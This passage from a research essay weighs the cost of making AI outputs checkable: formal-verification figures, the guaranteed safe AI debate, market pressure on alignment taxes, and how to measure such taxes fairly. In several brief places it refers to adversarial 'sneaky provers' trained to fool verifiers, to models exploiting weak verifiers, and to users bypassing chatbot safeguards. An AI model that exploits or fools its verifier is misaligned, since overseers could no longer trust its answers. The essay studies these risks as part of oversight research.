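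### Which figures carry over

The table sorts the main software figures by how far they apply to AI systems trained for oversight.

| Figure | How far it applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About $1.20 for an AI-written proof of a small program | Directly, for code with a finished specification | The AI system is doing the same task |
| Checking a SAT solver's "no" takes about as long as finding it | Directly for similar logic problems, and roughly for other exact tasks | The cost recurs with each answer, as it does for a language model |
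| CompCert's code runs 10–20% slower | Roughly | The loss comes from leaving out methods that are hard to justify, and provers may have to do the same |
| Symmetry breaking cuts solving time by 6–15% on ordinary problems | Roughly | As for CompCert, and the loss is much larger on some problems |
| seL4 took about six times as much work as its code alone | Not as a forecast | It measures expert labour on one unusually interdependent program |
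| Cost per line, and proof growing with the square of the specification | Not at all | A learned verifier has no lines of proof or written specification |
| Proving that a program ran correctly takes 10,000 to a million times the computation | Not at all | The proof would show that a model ran as advertised, not that its answer is right |

The range of 10% to 100% comes from the CompCert and SAT rows. OpenAI's 20-point loss of accuracy converts to a tax of about 100–200% in computation, at or above the top of that range. A tax that high is plausible for an early training method with a learned verifier. Its closeness to the range could also be a coincidence, since the figures measure different things and the conversion depends on how often a model fails repeatedly on the same problems.

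### Can a proof cover what an AI system does in the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal guarantees from programs to the effects of AI systems. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system took an action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier must show that the action meets the specification, according to the world model, before the system can carry it out. The AI system can remain a black box because the guarantee covers only its actions.

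The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no numerical guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Levels 8 and above give strong guarantees, which can include a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

They argue that testing isn't enough for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI tested one of its chatbots for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They also argue that guarantees could carry a lower tax in the long run, because developers have to repeat thorough tests for each new AI system but could reuse the same specifications and verification methods.

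Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the Perseverance rover's landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this did not prove that the rover would land successfully on Mars. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

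Dickson also doubts that anyone could build world models for the most serious threats. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to confirm that the DNA-synthesis machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes.

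Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the method moves the problem to the world model, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks such software would not be competitive with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that a world model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself, and that may be all a safety proof needs.

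Ammann applies this to viruses. Researchers could test whether any protein in a virus can help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. If none can, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. The developer would lose safe products because the method can't establish their safety, which is a legibility tax in a physical setting.

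Errors in a world model matter more over long plans. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is proven safe will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of avoiding any error is 99% for one step but only 37% for 100. Ammann proposes that the verifier confirm only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, then repeat the check as the system runs. This needs a reliable backup controller, which exists for some machines but is hard to imagine for a chatbot that has already given bad advice.

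Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to defend the method's feasibility, but talk about AI in general to defend its importance. Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a working demonstration.

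Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the proposal. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explains in the same discussion that a DNA-synthesis machine wouldn't have to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list, and a proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Such a proof is much closer to ordinary software verification, and it leaves the board to deal with most of the biology that Dickson considers impossible to model.

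ARIA's research programme has since moved towards the uses that the critics accept. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme shifted £18 million from training specialized AI models to building general verification tools, because frontier models had improved faster than expected. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind such verifiers. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where it usually needs to verify software.

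This change supports the critics' view of what is feasible in the near term, but it doesn't test whether the larger proposal would work. It also limits where the software figures apply. They remain useful for an AI system that writes a firewall, but are much less useful when the guarantee depends on a model of human bodies or human behaviour.

### How large a tax would developers pay?

Leike's argument about commercial products assumes that several companies have similarly capable models. If one company makes its model safer but worse at some task, customers who care about that task can go to a competitor. Switching is especially easy for businesses that use models through an API. A model that costs 10% more for the same results could lose many customers over time, unless regulation imposes the same tax on every company.

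Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards blocked some legitimate uses, and the other two became more popular. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the safeguards drove customers away.

AI systems that do alignment research don't have to win customers. Suppose developing a new AI system takes 100 units of computation, and the alignment research for it would take 1 unit using models with no performance tax. A tax of 1,000% adds 10 units, so the research takes 11 units, or 11% of the computation used for development. A company might well accept that for research it considers essential.

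The result depends on how small a share of the development cost the research would be without the tax. If the tax made the research cost 100 times as much, the research would take 100 units and double the cost of the project. A company could bear the same increase more easily if the untaxed research were 0.1% of the development cost, because the taxed research would then be 10% of it.

Leike also warns that taxes may compound. If each generation of aligned models helps to align the next, the tax has to stay roughly constant across generations. Suppose instead that the cost multiple doubles each time, while the untaxed research remains 1% of the development cost. The research would then take 11% of the development cost for the first generation, 22% for the second, 44% for the third and 88% for the fourth. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that verifiers are more difficult to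 harden against stronger provers.

Compounding would matter less if researchers needed to find only one solution that works for all later models. They would only have to raise enough money to cover the total cost, including the tax. If the research would cost $1 billion untaxed and funders would pay up to $50 billion, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to $11 billion and the project could still go ahead. Leike points out that the tax changes whether the project goes ahead only when the untaxed cost is already close to the most funders would pay.

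Delay is harder to excuse in either case, since alignment research has to keep up with AI capabilities. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates competition over performance, cost and date. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first sufficiently capable AI system improves itself very quickly and gives its owners a decisive advantage. A project that finished 100 days late would lose this race even if its system were twice as capable and cost half as much. In a slower contest over many years, date matters little, and even small differences in performance and cost can add up.

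A tax of 100–200% on OpenAI's checkable prover would therefore be far too high for a competitive market on Leike's assumptions, but bearable for some research. His market argument is weaker where customers would otherwise have to check the answer themselves than where they want only the answer.

### When checkability pays for itself

Whether a proof is worthwhile depends on its cost and on the errors it prevents. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that most software has gone unverified because its bugs were expected to cost less than a proof. Users, rather than developers, also bear most of the cost of bugs.

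Suppose a program's bugs would cost its users $100,000 and its developer $20,000, and a proof would prevent them all. At $50,000, the proof would save more than it costs overall, but the developer would lose $30,000 by paying for it. If the price fell to $10,000, the developer would gain too. Cheaper proofs can therefore suddenly change what companies verify, even if nobody makes them responsible for their users' losses.

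Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make proofs much cheaper and bring formal verification into ordinary software development. The price of small proofs has since fallen roughly as he expected. He also expected that people would no longer need to look at AI-written code that came with a proof. That prediction has held up less well, because agents sometimes write slow programs or alter their specifications. He foresaw that specifications would become the main difficulty, though he thought they would be far quicker to write than proofs had been.

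The same reasoning applies to answers that people have to review. Suppose a model's answer costs $1 in computation and a reviewer paid $60 an hour needs 10 minutes to check it, for a total of $11. If a checkable answer costs $2 but takes only 5 minutes to review, the total falls to $7. The performance tax is 100%, but the customer saves more than a third, whereas someone who never checks the answers would pay twice as much.

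Some alignment methods have improved performance, which is a negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A 2022 Anthropic study found that this made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. Leike reports that people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many.

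Comments on the 2024 article raise two objections. The first is that human feedback rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model trained only to be helpful might be even more capable, so the harmlessness training could still reduce capability. The second is that a company could spend the same money directly on capability. If that would improve the model more, choosing alignment still involves a loss.

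Both objections apply to checkability. The legibility tax is negative only if training for checkability produces a more accurate model than training for correctness alone. Neither OpenAI's joint training nor Kim and Lee's did this. A negative tax is more plausible on tasks without an answer key, where a model trained against a weak verifier learns to exploit that verifier. Making the verifier harder to exploit can then improve the results themselves, as it did in the experiments with reward models.

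A third comment points out that an alignment method can make models more useful even if safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI. A negative tax on one method would give companies a reason to adopt it, but it wouldn't show that the rest of the work needed for safety takes few resources.

### What developers should measure

Developers could compare checkable models with others much more fairly by giving both the same total computation. Suppose a model trained only for correctness uses 10 units of computation per answer and gets 80% right. A checkable system uses 10 units to solve the problem, 5 to rewrite the solution and 1 to verify it. It should be compared with the correctness-only model using 16 units per answer, which might get 83% right by reasoning for longer. Measuring the tax from 80% instead of 83% would understate it.

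The comparison should also count the computation used in training, including training the sneaky prover and every round of the verifier. Both systems need the same opportunity to reason before they write the graded solution. Results at several levels of computation would be more useful than a single pair of scores, because one system may improve faster than the other as computation increases.

Developers should measure two error rates for the verifier, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. They should do this after training new sneaky provers against the finished verifier, and report how much computation those provers had. If 3,000 independent attacks of one kind all fail, the success rate for that kind is probably below about 0.1%. That is only weak evidence about how often a different kind of attack would succeed, or the same attack with ten times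 the training.

Human checking time should be measured in tests where people take as long as they need to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 95%. OpenAI's study fixed the time at 45 seconds, so it can't show how many minutes of review a checkable solution would save. The tests should also include deliberately misleading solutions, as OpenAI's small pilot did, and let people use the tools they would have at work. Kim and Lee name a human study as a next step for their method.

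Finally, developers should report these results by task difficulty. Suppose 90% of the tasks are easy and checkability lowers accuracy on them by 1 percentage point, while it lowers accuracy on the hard ones by 30. The average loss is only 3.9 points, which looks tolerable, but most of the tasks in that average are ones people could have checked anyway. Developers could sort the tasks by how often the correctness-only model solves them over many attempts. They should also note which tasks the verifier can solve alone, since it may judge answers to those correctly without checking the prover's work.
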